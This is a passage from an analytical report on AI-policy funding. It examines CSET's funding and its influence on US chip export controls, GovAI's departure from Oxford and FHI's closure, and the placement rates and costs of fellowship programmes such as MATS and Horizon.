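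Those figures also need some care. CSET reported more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" for 2023, but it appears to have counted over 300 media interviews and quotations alongside over 300 briefings and eight testimonies to Congress. Media work is useful, but it isn't advice to a decision-maker. Similarly, about half of that year's 100 or more analyses were blog posts and commentaries.

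The fear that CSET's work would be premature proved wrong for the nearer-term questions. In May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, its cybersecurity project published a study of how people could use language models to automate disinformation. CSET's researchers held a workshop on the same subject with OpenAI and Stanford that October, and briefed the White House science office on the resulting report in early 2023. CSET also had staff it could send when Congress became interested.

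The fear has held up better for the more speculative risks. In the summer of 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research. The experts disagreed strongly, and CSET recorded where they agreed, where they truly differed and what data might settle the matter. That is useful to policymakers, but it falls well short of advice on what to do.

The second reservation, that CSET might bring on regulation too early, is hard to test because ChatGPT's release would have drawn Congress's attention to AI whatever CSET did. CSET does not lobby, although its publications may give its researchers' views on what would improve security. In 2024 its governance researchers argued that American agencies could address AI safety under existing laws and need not wait for a comprehensive new one. In 2025 three of its analysts wrote in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, against a proposal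 in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Both came well after the public debate had started. The federal action most closely linked to CSET's research was a restriction on trade with China.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced computer chips and the equipment for making them. Developers train AI systems on large numbers of these chips, which a few companies make. Those companies depend on a small number of suppliers for the most advanced equipment. A government with authority over these firms can therefore slow AI development in another country.

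CSET says it contributed substantially to the thinking behind such controls. It wrote that its research was the first to highlight how much advanced chips matter for AI research and American security, and that it identified ways to limit China's access by mapping the supply chain. Toner wrote in 2026 that the first of these papers came out a year before the pandemic's chip shortages reached the front pages. When the shortages came, CSET's staff had the analysis ready and formed relationships with officials and members of Congress. CSET also says this work helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put billions of dollars into securing America's chip supply.

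CSET says its work helped inform thinking, in more than one administration, about restricting the machinery China needed to make chips. It does not say it proposed the October 2022 rule on the chips themselves. By its account, after the administration moved to control the chips, CSET researchers turned to a loophole that still let Chinese companies rent the same chips through cloud services abroad. They wrote a two-part series on what the government could do about this under existing law, and later explained the revised rules of October 2023.

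This is CSET's own account, in a report that also thanks its donors, and the other evidence is indirect. Some former staff were working for the National Security Council and the White House science office by August 2021, more than a year before the rules, and Matheny had also gone to the White House. These people could have brought CSET's ideas to the drafters, whether or not the drafters read its reports. CSET also lists the National Security Commission on AI among the bodies that cited its research, but Matheny was one of the commissioners, so that citation is weak evidence that anyone independent of CSET read the research.

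Alan Estevez, who headed the part of the Commerce Department that issued the rules, gave the main speech at CSET's symposium in April 2025 and joined its new advisory board that October. He evidently thought well of the centre by then, but this doesn't show that he or his staff relied on its papers in 2022.

The most independent sign that CSET's research mattered comes from Chinese officials, who had no reason to flatter the centre. In May 2023 they announced that they would close off some foreign access to public information because of studies by think tanks such as CSET, according to Wikipedia's article on the centre. However, they were objecting to what researchers could learn from Chinese records, which has little to do with how American officials designed the export rules.

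CSET probably supplied useful analysis on a question that officials would have faced anyway. Rivalry with China and the pandemic shortages had made chips a political issue without its help. CSET could add a detailed account of which machines mattered and who supplied them, finished before officials needed it. The neoliberals had been in a similar position in the 1970s. Testimony from the people who drafted the rules would show how much they relied on CSET.

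Even if CSET's part was large, it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy should count it as a success on the terms it set in 2019. The controls may reduce danger by leaving fewer countries able to build the most advanced systems. They may also convince Chinese leaders that China is in a race, which is one of the emergent effects Open Philanthropy had feared. CSET has also published research that complicates the case for controls, so it is at least not promoting a single position. It surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that skilled people, rather than computing power alone, were the main resource for progress.

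### People trained for government

CSET could count a researcher's move to a government job towards its third goal. By August 2021 its former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Congress and other parts of government, and some had gone to Stanford University. Other staff held temporary fellowships in Congress and the executive branch without leaving CSET, an arrangement similar to the one that sent Will Hunt to the Commerce Department.

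CSET also teaches its staff how government works, in introductory sessions called "Policy 101" and "Military 101". It runs workshops on writing and data, and hosts talks in which people from various careers describe their working day. Staff can study for further degrees through Georgetown's tuition scheme. Student research assistants get some of this training, but less than staff do. CSET employed 37 student interns in 2023.

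It is hard to say how much difference this made. CSET named the offices its alumni had joined but did not say how many alumni had joined them. Many of the people it hired, including most of its founders, already had careers in government, and some would have gone back without CSET. The Olin fellowships in law are hard to assess for the same reason. The case that CSET made a difference is strongest for its younger analysts and students, who arrived with less experience. Journalists later cited the movement of people from grantees into government when criticising Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington.

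At least four of the six non-resident researchers the centre listed in July 2026 were former staff, including its first director of analysis.

### Money and posts after the grant

Open Philanthropy's money was supposed to last through 2025, and until then CSET had no other source of comparable size. In its report for 2023, CSET grouped donors by the size of their gifts and listed only Open Philanthropy above $100 million. The next largest donors, the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, had each given between $1 million and $6 million. Even if every other donor had given the most its band allowed, their gifts would have totalled about $22 million, so Open Philanthropy had supplied at least four-fifths of CSET's funding. Murdick promised in the same report that CSET would diversify its funding in 2024.

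CSET did not list Open Philanthropy among its donors for 2025. The two largest were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which each gave at least $1 million. The Hewlett, NobleReach and Smith Richardson foundations and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Danzig, whose report had shaped the original diagnosis, gave less. The minimums of the donors' reported ranges add up to about $2.4 million, far below the $13 million a year of the 2021 grant, but the true total could be several times higher because the top range has no upper limit. As of September 2026, CSET still listed Open Philanthropy as the only donor that had ever given it $10 million or more.

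The new donors also create possible conflicts of interest. Apple, Nvidia and the defence contractors Leidos and Forterra all gave money in 2025, and CSET writes about chip exports and military purchasing. Nvidia gave less than $15,000, which is too little to buy much influence, but Google.org gave more than 60 times as much. Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI are among CSET's past donors. CSET has also started the CSET Forum, a group of paying supporters open to companies, foundations and individuals. To protect its independence, CSET requires staff to disclose outside interests, reviews those disclosures twice a year and can take people off projects where they have a conflict. These rules cover individual researchers, but they do less to address the chance that a centre short of money will avoid subjects that upset its donors.

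As its funding changed, CSET appointed Toner interim executive director from 2 September 2025, in place of Murdick (CSET 2025). She and a new director of analysis, Cara LaPointe, reviewed the centre's strategy and chose four priorities for 2026: the American and Chinese technology industries, the responsible use of AI in national security, a project to extract information from large collections of scientific papers, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. The last is closest to what Open Philanthropy had in mind in 2019, and Toner said CSET would expand its work there. She was still interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, but by that summer her CSET staff profile (*Helen Toner*) listed her as executive director.

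Toner, Hannas and Sulmeyer (now a faculty affiliate) are the only members of the founding team described in 2019 who still appear in CSET's *Our Team* list. In July 2026 the list had 56 names, or 49 without Sulmeyer and the non-resident researchers. CSET had 63 full-time staff in 2023, so it has probably shrunk by about a fifth, although the list does not show who works part time. It is still about as large as it was in August 2021. Most of the posts have therefore outlasted the period Open Philanthropy agreed to fund, but only by a few months, and CSET may still be spending some of that funding.

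## Leaving a university: GovAI's move out of Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should handle AI and trains people to work on the subject. It began inside the University of Oxford, but a job offer to its founder and a decision by the university forced it to leave in 2021. Its funders paid for the move, though they had not planned it. By contrast, Open Philanthropy paid to create CSET because it wanted such a centre to exist, and CSET has stayed inside Georgetown since it opened.

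### Origins and the break with Oxford

GovAI's predecessors were the Global Politics of AI Research Group, a mostly unpaid group at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, which followed at Oxford in 2017. According to GovAI, Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It published its first research agenda the same year. GovAI also credits a paper by Dafoe and colleagues, which treats AI as a problem of cooperation, with prompting donors to create a $15 million foundation for cooperative AI.

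In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Oxford told the group that he could not hold both posts and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment. CSET's founder left the same year, but Georgetown kept the centre and a colleague took over. GovAI also had a successor available, Ben Garfinkel, who had helped start the Yale group, but a new director could not restore its status at Oxford.

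GovAI's staff gave other reasons for becoming a nonprofit. They had already considered it because they expected much lower administrative costs and more freedom to try new activities. Most of its members also worked elsewhere, at other universities, companies and think tanks. GovAI published these reasons after Oxford had made its decision, so they don't show that the group would have left otherwise.

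### A move in two stages

GovAI was still setting up the organisation, forming a board and raising money when it announced the move. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates GovAI's independence to June 2021, but that was nearer the start of the process than the end. Garfinkel wrote in a review of 2021 that the work took "several months". His colleagues Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux did much of it. They completed the departure from Oxford, found a legal home, revised the management structure, built a website and raised $3.8 million for the coming years.

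After leaving Oxford, GovAI operated under a fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives donations for a project and takes legal responsibility for it. The Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to be the sponsor, and GovAI's later documents name the sponsor as Effective Ventures, the charity that ran the centre. The arrangement let GovAI accept grants and employ people before it had a charity of its own, but GovAI still had a legal parent. According to its policy on conflicts of interest, it was under the authority of Effective Ventures' trustees while the sponsorship lasted. GovAI promised to follow the recommendations of its own advisory board, though they were not binding.

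GovAI first announced that Dafoe would stay as co-leader, but by the time it relaunched, Garfinkel was running it as acting director. Dafoe, who now led DeepMind's team on long-term AI strategy and governance, had become president, advising GovAI and working on some of its research. The advisory board consisted of Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the philosopher Toby Ord. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder.

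The relaunched GovAI had a core team of ten, including Garfinkel and Dafoe. It kept its office in Oxford, in the same building as FHI, where Garfinkel was still a research fellow and head of the AI governance team. GovAI gave itself about two years to experiment, and said it would drop any activities it wasn't convinced were useful.

The second stage came in 2024, when GovAI left Effective Ventures. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the new structure, an American tax-exempt charity that controls a British non-profit company. The advisory board became a formal board of directors, and Dafoe and Cotra left it. After considering dozens of candidates, the board added Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a research programme on AI at Cambridge.

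GovAI also had to replace the services its sponsor had provided. Its operations team more than doubled in 2024, partly for this reason, and it completed its first audit in 2025. Leaving Oxford had taken months, but becoming legally independent took about three years. A funder that helps a group leave its parent body and become a separate organisation should expect to pay for lawyers, accountants and administrators long after the relaunch.

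### Early money and company donations

GovAI decided to become a nonprofit before it looked for money. According to the EA Forum article, Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million by July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds, the group of funds that includes the Long-Term Future Fund, more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy supplied about four-fifths of the three funders' total. Effective Altruism Funds was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so GovAI's legal sponsor was connected to one of its donors.

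These sums don't account for all of the $3.8 million that GovAI raised in 2021. GovAI also thanked the Center for Emerging Risk Research and a donor who gave through Effective Giving. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about this donor, GovAI removed the name from its review and replied that the donor wished to remain anonymous. It described the donor only as a nonprofit with funding from outside the AI industry.

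The same reader had already questioned Dafoe's two roles. He pointed out that DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that rules on AI could affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda included how governments might control AI companies, and one of its leaders was about to work for such a company. The reader later withdrew his claim that Alphabet was legally obliged to maximise its share price, but his main objection didn't depend on it. Oxford's refusal had kept one person from holding both posts there. By leaving, GovAI made the combination possible and had to write its own rules for it.

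GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation, and that its policy work had rarely judged whether there should be more or less of it. It planned to require people with a clear conflict of interest to recuse themselves from decisions, such as whether to publish a ranking of how responsibly AI companies behaved. It also hoped for a board on which neither industry, policy nor academia had a majority.

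After the relaunch, GovAI stated in a published policy that it did not "currently" accept money from private companies. The reader welcomed this but wanted a permanent ban, because even the possibility of future funding could influence research. He also suggested that the whole board should have to approve money from outside the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He argued that it would often be unclear whether a donation threatened GovAI's independence, and that its leaders would be tempted to decide it didn't.

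A later version of GovAI's policy still uses the word "currently" when it rules out donations from for-profit organisations. It also rules out any donation that GovAI believes might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work. People with a moderate or strong conflict of interest must step aside from the decision, and those with a strong conflict must not offer opinions on it either. Dafoe left the board in 2024, which went further than these rules required, and GovAI did not say why.

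GovAI's policy on donations is stricter than that of CSET, which accepts company money. It also excludes some of the richest potential donors to work on AI, so GovAI has to rely on philanthropists, few of whom fund this field. The policy does not cover ties to the companies through people. Four of the affiliates GovAI listed in 2026, including Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind.

GovAI did not get the mixed board it had hoped for. After the two new directors joined, four of the five directors worked at universities, including Toner, whose centre is part of Georgetown.

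### What independence gained and lost

Garfinkel said the main gain from leaving Oxford was more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme design. GovAI's later growth is consistent with this, although it was gradual at first. GovAI grew from a core team of ten at its relaunch to about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, then doubled in two years. The faster growth came when governments were becoming much more interested in AI, so it is hard to know how much of it was due to independence.

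A clearer gain from leaving the university was freedom over location. In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office to London to be nearer policymakers and a larger pool of recruits, which would have been much harder for a research centre within Oxford University. In October it opened its first fellowship in Washington.

A nonprofit can also set its own salaries, which matters because AI companies recruit the same people. Even so, GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) lists three core staff who had left, two for the AI company Anthropic and one for the think tank RAND.

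GovAI's accounts show the loss of shared services but not the saving it expected from leaving Oxford. In 2023, under its sponsor, it spent $1.1 million of its $3.9 million on overheads, or about 28%. GovAI did not publish what Oxford had cost it, so this figure can't show whether leaving was cheaper. Facilities and equipment, whose costs a university can spread over many departments, took about a fifth of GovAI's $11.9 million budget in 2025, or roughly $2.4 million, up from about $600,000 the year before. Part of the increase was the one-off cost of fitting out the London office.

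GovAI also cannot award degrees, so anyone who wants a doctorate has to enrol elsewhere. It has no students of its own to hire as research assistants, whereas CSET hires Georgetown students.

A university's reputation matters most to a group that few people have heard of. By the time GovAI left, it had published under Oxford's name for several years, and it kept some of the connection through individuals. Robert Trager, its international governance lead, is also co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the International Telecommunication Union.

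Officials did not seem to mind that GovAI had left Oxford. Anderljung became a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and GovAI staff worked on secondment in the British government. GovAI reports both itself, but both involve named public bodies. A group starting in 2016 without Oxford's name would probably have found it harder to get officials' attention.

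### The institute that stayed

FHI, GovAI's former host, stayed at Oxford and closed on 16 April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about humanity's future. James Martin, who also supported an interdisciplinary school at Oxford, provided the first funding. FHI needed him because academic funders prefer subjects with an established discipline and reputation, which FHI lacked. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history of the institute by a long-serving member.

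In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its staff took on some less relevant work to win academic grants, and the university's appointment panels included outside academics who had to understand a candidate's work. Sandberg describes the institute as a greenhouse, where researchers would start work on a neglected topic, attract people to it and let it become independent once it was established. GovAI fits that description, although its departure depended on Dafoe's job offer as well as on how established the subject was.

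The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, though its researchers also came from computer science, mathematics and economics. In its closing statement, FHI blamed the troubles of its final years on "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. From 2020 the Faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes Sandberg's harsher phrase, "gradual suffocation".

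Sandberg did not put all the blame on the Faculty. The Decoder reported that he concluded FHI may have needed to invest more in university politics and in its relations with the Faculty. He also warned that his history was neither unbiased nor complete. The institute's statement does not explain the Faculty's decisions, so the public account of the closure comes mostly from FHI's side.

The hiring freeze began about a year before GovAI left. GovAI did not mention the freeze when it announced the move, but when Garfinkel later described what had become more flexible, he named hiring and fundraising first. If GovAI had stayed in FHI, the freeze would probably have applied to it too. In May 2024, the month after FHI closed, GovAI had 25 staff.

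This is not enough to show that AI research groups should avoid universities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative works at Oxford on nearly the same subject as GovAI, and CSET grew quickly at Georgetown. FHI's trouble was with one faculty, and it had no other host ready when that relationship failed. A larger grant can't repair such a relationship if the host has forbidden fundraising, but before making a grant, a funder can ask who controls hiring, whether the centre depends on one professor's appointment, and what would happen to the staff if the host withdrew.

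### Staff, budget and funders by 2026

GovAI's annual reports, the latest of which is *Annual Report 2025*, show its growth since 2023. The staff figures include people in one-year visiting posts.

| Year | Full-time staff at year's end | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 20 | $3.9 million |
| 2024 | 30 | $6.07 million |
| 2025 | 40 | $11.9 million |

Spending rose much faster than staff in 2025, partly because the budget also pays for the London office and more short-term fellows. GovAI expected to expand its research team by another 25–50% in 2026 and was opening an office in Washington.

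GovAI's 2026 staff page, *Team*, lists 60 people, not counting affiliates and directors. Seventeen of them hold visiting or scholar posts, which usually last a year. About half of the 60 work in management, operations, recruitment and other support, a high proportion for a research centre. This is partly because GovAI is independent, though its support staff also run its training programmes. The permanent research team has only about ten people. Even so, the group began at Yale with mostly unpaid members and now has several dozen full-time posts outside its visiting programme. It has also employed its core research staff for longer than many grants last. Judged by whether it staffed a gap, GovAI has succeeded in its own area of AI governance.

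GovAI's funders have changed less than its size. In 2024 it expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its costs for two years, including some growth. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a further $2.8 million, after another award in May. Other named donors in 2023 and 2024 included Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation and the Fickel Family Foundation, and GovAI received large anonymous gifts. For 2025 it named Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and many smaller online donors.

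GovAI has said for years that it wants to depend less on a few donors. In 2024 it expected to hire a full-time fundraiser that year, and in its next annual report it expected to hire one in 2025, but its 2026 staff page lists nobody with that title.

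## Paying people to enter the field: fellowships

In GovAI's review of 2021, Ben Garfinkel thanked the people who had changed careers to work on AI governance. He wrote that many had made large sacrifices to enter the field, such as retraining, moving across the world, dropping promising projects or leaving better-paid careers. A fellowship shifts part of that burden to a funder, which pays someone to study, do research or work in an office for a fixed period and hopes they will stay in the field afterward.

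AI safety funders have used three kinds of fellowship. Doctoral funding supports a PhD student for several years. A placement fellowship pays a person's salary while they work in a government office or think tank. A research fellowship lets a newcomer do research under a mentor for weeks or months.

### Doctoral funding

Open Philanthropy chose seven doctoral students in machine learning from more than 180 applicants for the first class of its AI Fellowship in May 2018, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, and for students who wanted to make the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research.

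Fellows stayed at their universities and kept their advisers, and the fellowship ended when they finished their doctorates. Aditi Raghunathan, one of the first seven, was a second-year student under Percy Liang at Stanford and wanted to make machine learning systems provably reliable. Open Philanthropy gave fellows a broad mandate to consider which research would be most valuable. It planned to bring them together once or twice a year because it also wanted to build a community.

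*Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal 2021) set out the terms for the next class of fellows. They would get $40,000 a year to live on, plus tuition and fees, for up to five years, with the possibility of renewal. Students who already had funding were welcome to apply.

Competition for places grew. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* lists eight fellows from more than 175 applicants, much like the first year. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* reports that the number of applicants had doubled, and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists four fellows from 397 applicants. The last class was the largest, with eleven students listed in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*.

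| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Amount committed | Amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | Over 180 | $1,135,000 | $162,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | Over 175 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | Over 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not stated | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

In total, Open Philanthropy committed about $8.6 million to 40 students, an average of $215,000 each. These are estimates, since tuition and exchange rates could change. Good Ventures records the 2021 class differently, with five fellows and $1.3 million, but using those figures barely changes the average. Five years of the stipend alone would cost $200,000, more than the average award in 2022, so Open Philanthropy must have expected many of that year's fellows to receive funding for less than the full five years.

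The 2022 class appears to have been the last, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published its reasons for stopping. The design was slow, since students who joined in 2018 could receive funding until 2023 and those who joined in 2022 could receive it until 2027.

The class announcements report who got the money and how much, but don't follow fellows into their later careers. Even a full list of jobs would be weak evidence of the fellowship's effect, because the fellows were likely to become researchers anyway. They were already in doctoral programs or about to start, and some had other funding. The money may have changed what they studied and whom they knew, which matters, but it probably added few people to machine learning. The Olin fellowships at Yale Law School had the same weakness.

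### Placement fellowships

TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress as policy advisers, has run longer than any of the AI programmes. It covers all of technology policy, including AI. It started in 2015 and had two fellows in its first class, in 2016. In January 2026 it placed 15. Khan, in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, puts the total at nearly 140 fellows.

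TechCongress has two tracks, one for people early in their careers and one for people in mid-career. Applicants, many of whom have never worked in government, write a policy memo and complete several rounds of interviews, and TechCongress checks their references. Successful applicants choose a member's office or a committee with TechCongress's help and report to a senior staffer there, such as the legislative director (TechCongress, 2026).

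The evaluator David Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors about the fellowship year for *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018). Seven fellows had drafted letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, and six had helped prepare hearings, but only two had worked on bills. Supervisors especially valued fellows in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, where a fellow could tell whether a technical claim was true. Most fellows could take on serious work within two months. One filled in for a departed colleague until the office found a replacement.

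Shorr and TechCongress's founder agreed to study how fellows could work well, rather than judge the organisation's performance. He put his advice on running the organisation in a separate, confidential report. His study is good evidence about how a placement works, but weak evidence about whether the programme changed anyone's career.

TechCongress wants congressional offices to see the value of technical staff and then pay for such posts themselves. By 2018, two senators' offices had hired their fellows. By June 2025, TechCongress had placed 123 people, and 30 of them had become full-time congressional staff, according to the announcement of its 2026 call for applications. That is 24%, or slightly more excluding fellows still serving. Two thirds of its alumni work in the public sector or in what TechCongress calls social impact.

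Open Philanthropy ran its own placement fellowship in technology policy before the programme of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, replaced it. Horizon has placed fellows since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy. In a 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, it counted more than 80 fellows so far and another 35 in that year's cohort, its largest.

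Before placing its fellows, Horizon has them practise writing memos and analysing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington with dozens of specialists. For the 2027 cohort, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a matching stage in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most get several offers. Once they start, Horizon pays their salary and benefits and the host directs their work, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Hosts have included the Department of Defense, congressional committees and CSET.

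Horizon reports that it has placed all, or nearly all, of its fellows. Hosts get a trained specialist without paying a salary, so this figure mainly shows that Horizon chooses presentable people and that offices welcome free help. A better test is whether employers hire fellows afterwards, when they have to pay them. In its call for the 2026 cohort, Horizon stated that all its alumni had gone on to full-time policy or public service posts or to graduate study. In its later job advert, it claimed only that "a large majority" stay in such careers, probably because the group of alumni has grown and some have left.

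Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in Washington policy for its outside assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Every fellow it spoke to credited Horizon with a meaningful part in their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. People also tend to speak well of a programme that has recently given them a salary and a good job.

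### Research fellowships

GovAI runs seasonal fellowships for people who want to try research on AI governance. Its general donors, chiefly Open Philanthropy, pay for them along with the rest of its work. GovAI's review of 2021 details the year's papers and talks but omits the number of fellows, the cost per fellow and where they went afterward. GovAI's later budgets combine spending on fellows with spending on offices and research.

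MATS has published far more. Its first five fellows were all nominated from an introductory course on AI safety. One of them, Ryan Kidd, later joined the staff and is now co-executive director. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explained that MATS outgrew its fiscal sponsor after a couple of years and became a separate charity, much as GovAI did. The interviewer had donated to MATS, and MATS sponsors the podcast, so Kidd did not face hard questioning.

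By the winter of 2023–24, its fifth round, MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, according to MATS's retrospective. For the tenth round, in summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied. MATS (2026) describes how it chose among them:

1. Applicants described their background and picked a research track. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. Language models scored the remaining applications. In the track for experimental research, the score gave half its weight to research skills, 35% to technical ability and 15% to soft skills. About 600 applicants went through.
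3. Those 600 chose particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put some 63 more people on a waiting list.

About 6% of applicants got an offer. Kidd had earlier put the acceptance rate at about 15% in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, so entry has become much harder even though the programme has roughly doubled in size.

MATS fellows receive a grant from a third party and do not become employees. MATS provides housing, an office and a community, and the fellows' mentors are researchers at AI companies, nonprofits and elsewhere. MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter of 2023–24 on the advice of its alumni. It also budgets $12,000 of computing per fellow. Fellows must justify what they spend, and most use far less. MATS's funders include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

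The first stage lasts three months. About three quarters of fellows then continue for another six months, sometimes a year. Kidd thinks much of the best follow-up work happens in this extension. At the end, a fellow should have a paper or other research output, and a reference from a senior researcher whom employers know.

MATS had 446 fellows in total by January 2026. Kidd said that 80% of them had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety and that about 98% had work of some kind. He included in the 80% some independent researchers who live on temporary grants from Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund.

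MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 answered. That is 28% of the January total, and probably a somewhat higher share of those who had finished by then. Kidd's 80% amounts to about 357 people, so it must be based on other information as well. MATS regards the survey results as an upper bound on the program's effect, because alumni who are doing well are more likely to reply.

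The survey's employment figures are also hard to interpret. In the most recent group, 94% of respondents are listed as working at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap or some answers are miscoded. Elsewhere in the same analysis, the share at AI safety organisations is "50–80%+". The publication figures are easier to use. Between 64% and 100% of respondents in the earlier groups had published something after MATS, compared with 33% to 40% in the latest two, which had had less time to publish.

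### Why placement rates mislead

MATS accepts about 5% of applicants, and the AI Fellowship accepted as few as 1%. Programmes this selective pick people with strong records who already care about the subject, and many of them would have entered the field without a fellowship. If 80% of fellows end up in the field, the programme's effect is 80% minus the share who would have entered it anyway. Programmes do not publish that share on their websites.

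The most direct way to estimate a fellowship's effect is to compare fellows with finalists who were not selected. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) did this for 17 cohorts of applicants to four American public service fellowships, none of them about AI. It used public professional profiles to track both groups' study and work from ten years before they applied to up to nine years after.

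In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap shrank over time but was still there eight years after the programme began. Fellows were no more likely to be employed overall, so the programmes seem to have changed where people worked. Finalists more often went into universities, consulting, law or private companies.

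The same study found that 57% of the finalists who did not become fellows also worked in government at some point afterwards. A raw placement rate therefore overstates a programme's effect, because it includes many fellows who would have entered government anyway.

Linos and colleagues compared how each group's careers changed after the application, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between fellows and finalists, such as a lifelong interest in public service. But if the selectors were good at spotting people who were just about to commit to a government career, some of the 30 points reflects their choices rather than the effect of the fellowship. The result may also not carry over to AI. Agencies that host fellows in some of these programmes can hire them directly at the end, skipping a federal recruitment process that takes 98 days on average, whereas an AI safety nonprofit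 with ten staff may have no vacancy.

No AI fellowship seems to have published a comparison of this kind, so the available evidence is testimony. Kidd has written that fellows who had already done AI safety research generally considered MATS much better than their alternatives, or critical for finding collaborators and co-founders. When the 2025 survey asked alumni how MATS had helped, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three benefits are about getting hired. They could be decisive for someone with no contacts, but a well-connected applicant would already have had them.

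Kidd suggests comparing MATS with the path of a junior researcher who applies for funding, moves to a city where the field is concentrated and hopes to find a mentor there. He adds that many people MATS turned away were very capable, and that some already had experience in AI safety but could find nothing better. If so, the programme does more than endorse people who would have succeeded anyway, although Kidd is not an independent source, since he chose its participants and runs it.

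MATS already has the data for a better test of what it adds. In its own analysis of several cohorts, scores on a standard coding test strongly predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. Everything in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the differences in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Some of this weakness is expected, because MATS had already excluded weak applicants and the rest were similar. But if selectors can barely distinguish good applicants from very good ones, people just below the cutoff are much like those just above it. Following the 63 people on the 2026 waiting list for a few years, alongside the lowest-ranked people who received offers, would give a fair estimate of the program's effect. MATS would have to allow for those who reapply and get in later, since returning applicants do better than first-timers.

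### What an added entrant costs

An added entrant is a person who works in the field because of the fellowship. The cost per added entrant is the cost per fellow divided by the share of fellows who stay in the field and would not have entered it without the programme.

A MATS fellow paid $30 an hour for twelve 40-hour weeks receives $14,400, and the full computing budget of $12,000 brings the cost to $26,400. Since 80% of fellows stay in the field, that comes to $33,000 for each one who stays.

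The last step, and the uncertain one, is to estimate how many of those who stayed would not have entered the field without MATS. A low estimate of 10% puts the cost per added entrant at $330,000, and a high estimate of 50% puts it at $66,000. The study of government fellowships suggests a figure between these. If MATS raised its fellows' chance of entering the field by 30 points, from 50% to 80%, then 30 of every 80 who stayed, or 37.5%, did so because of the programme, and an added entrant costs $88,000.

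All three results are too low, because $26,400 leaves out housing, offices, staff, mentors' time and the extension, which lasts at least twice as long as the first stage. If the true cost per fellow were four times as high, the cost per added entrant would rise in proportion, to between $264,000 and $1.3 million. The higher figure would still be five times the lower, so comparing fellows with applicants on the waiting list would help more than better cost data.

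For the doctoral fellowship, the calculation starts at $215,000 per fellow. Even if every fellow stayed in AI safety, which is generous, each added entrant would cost $430,000 on the high assumption and $2.15 million on the low one. These figures overstate the case against the fellowship, because the money also paid for up to five years of research from each student, whereas the first stage of MATS pays for three months.

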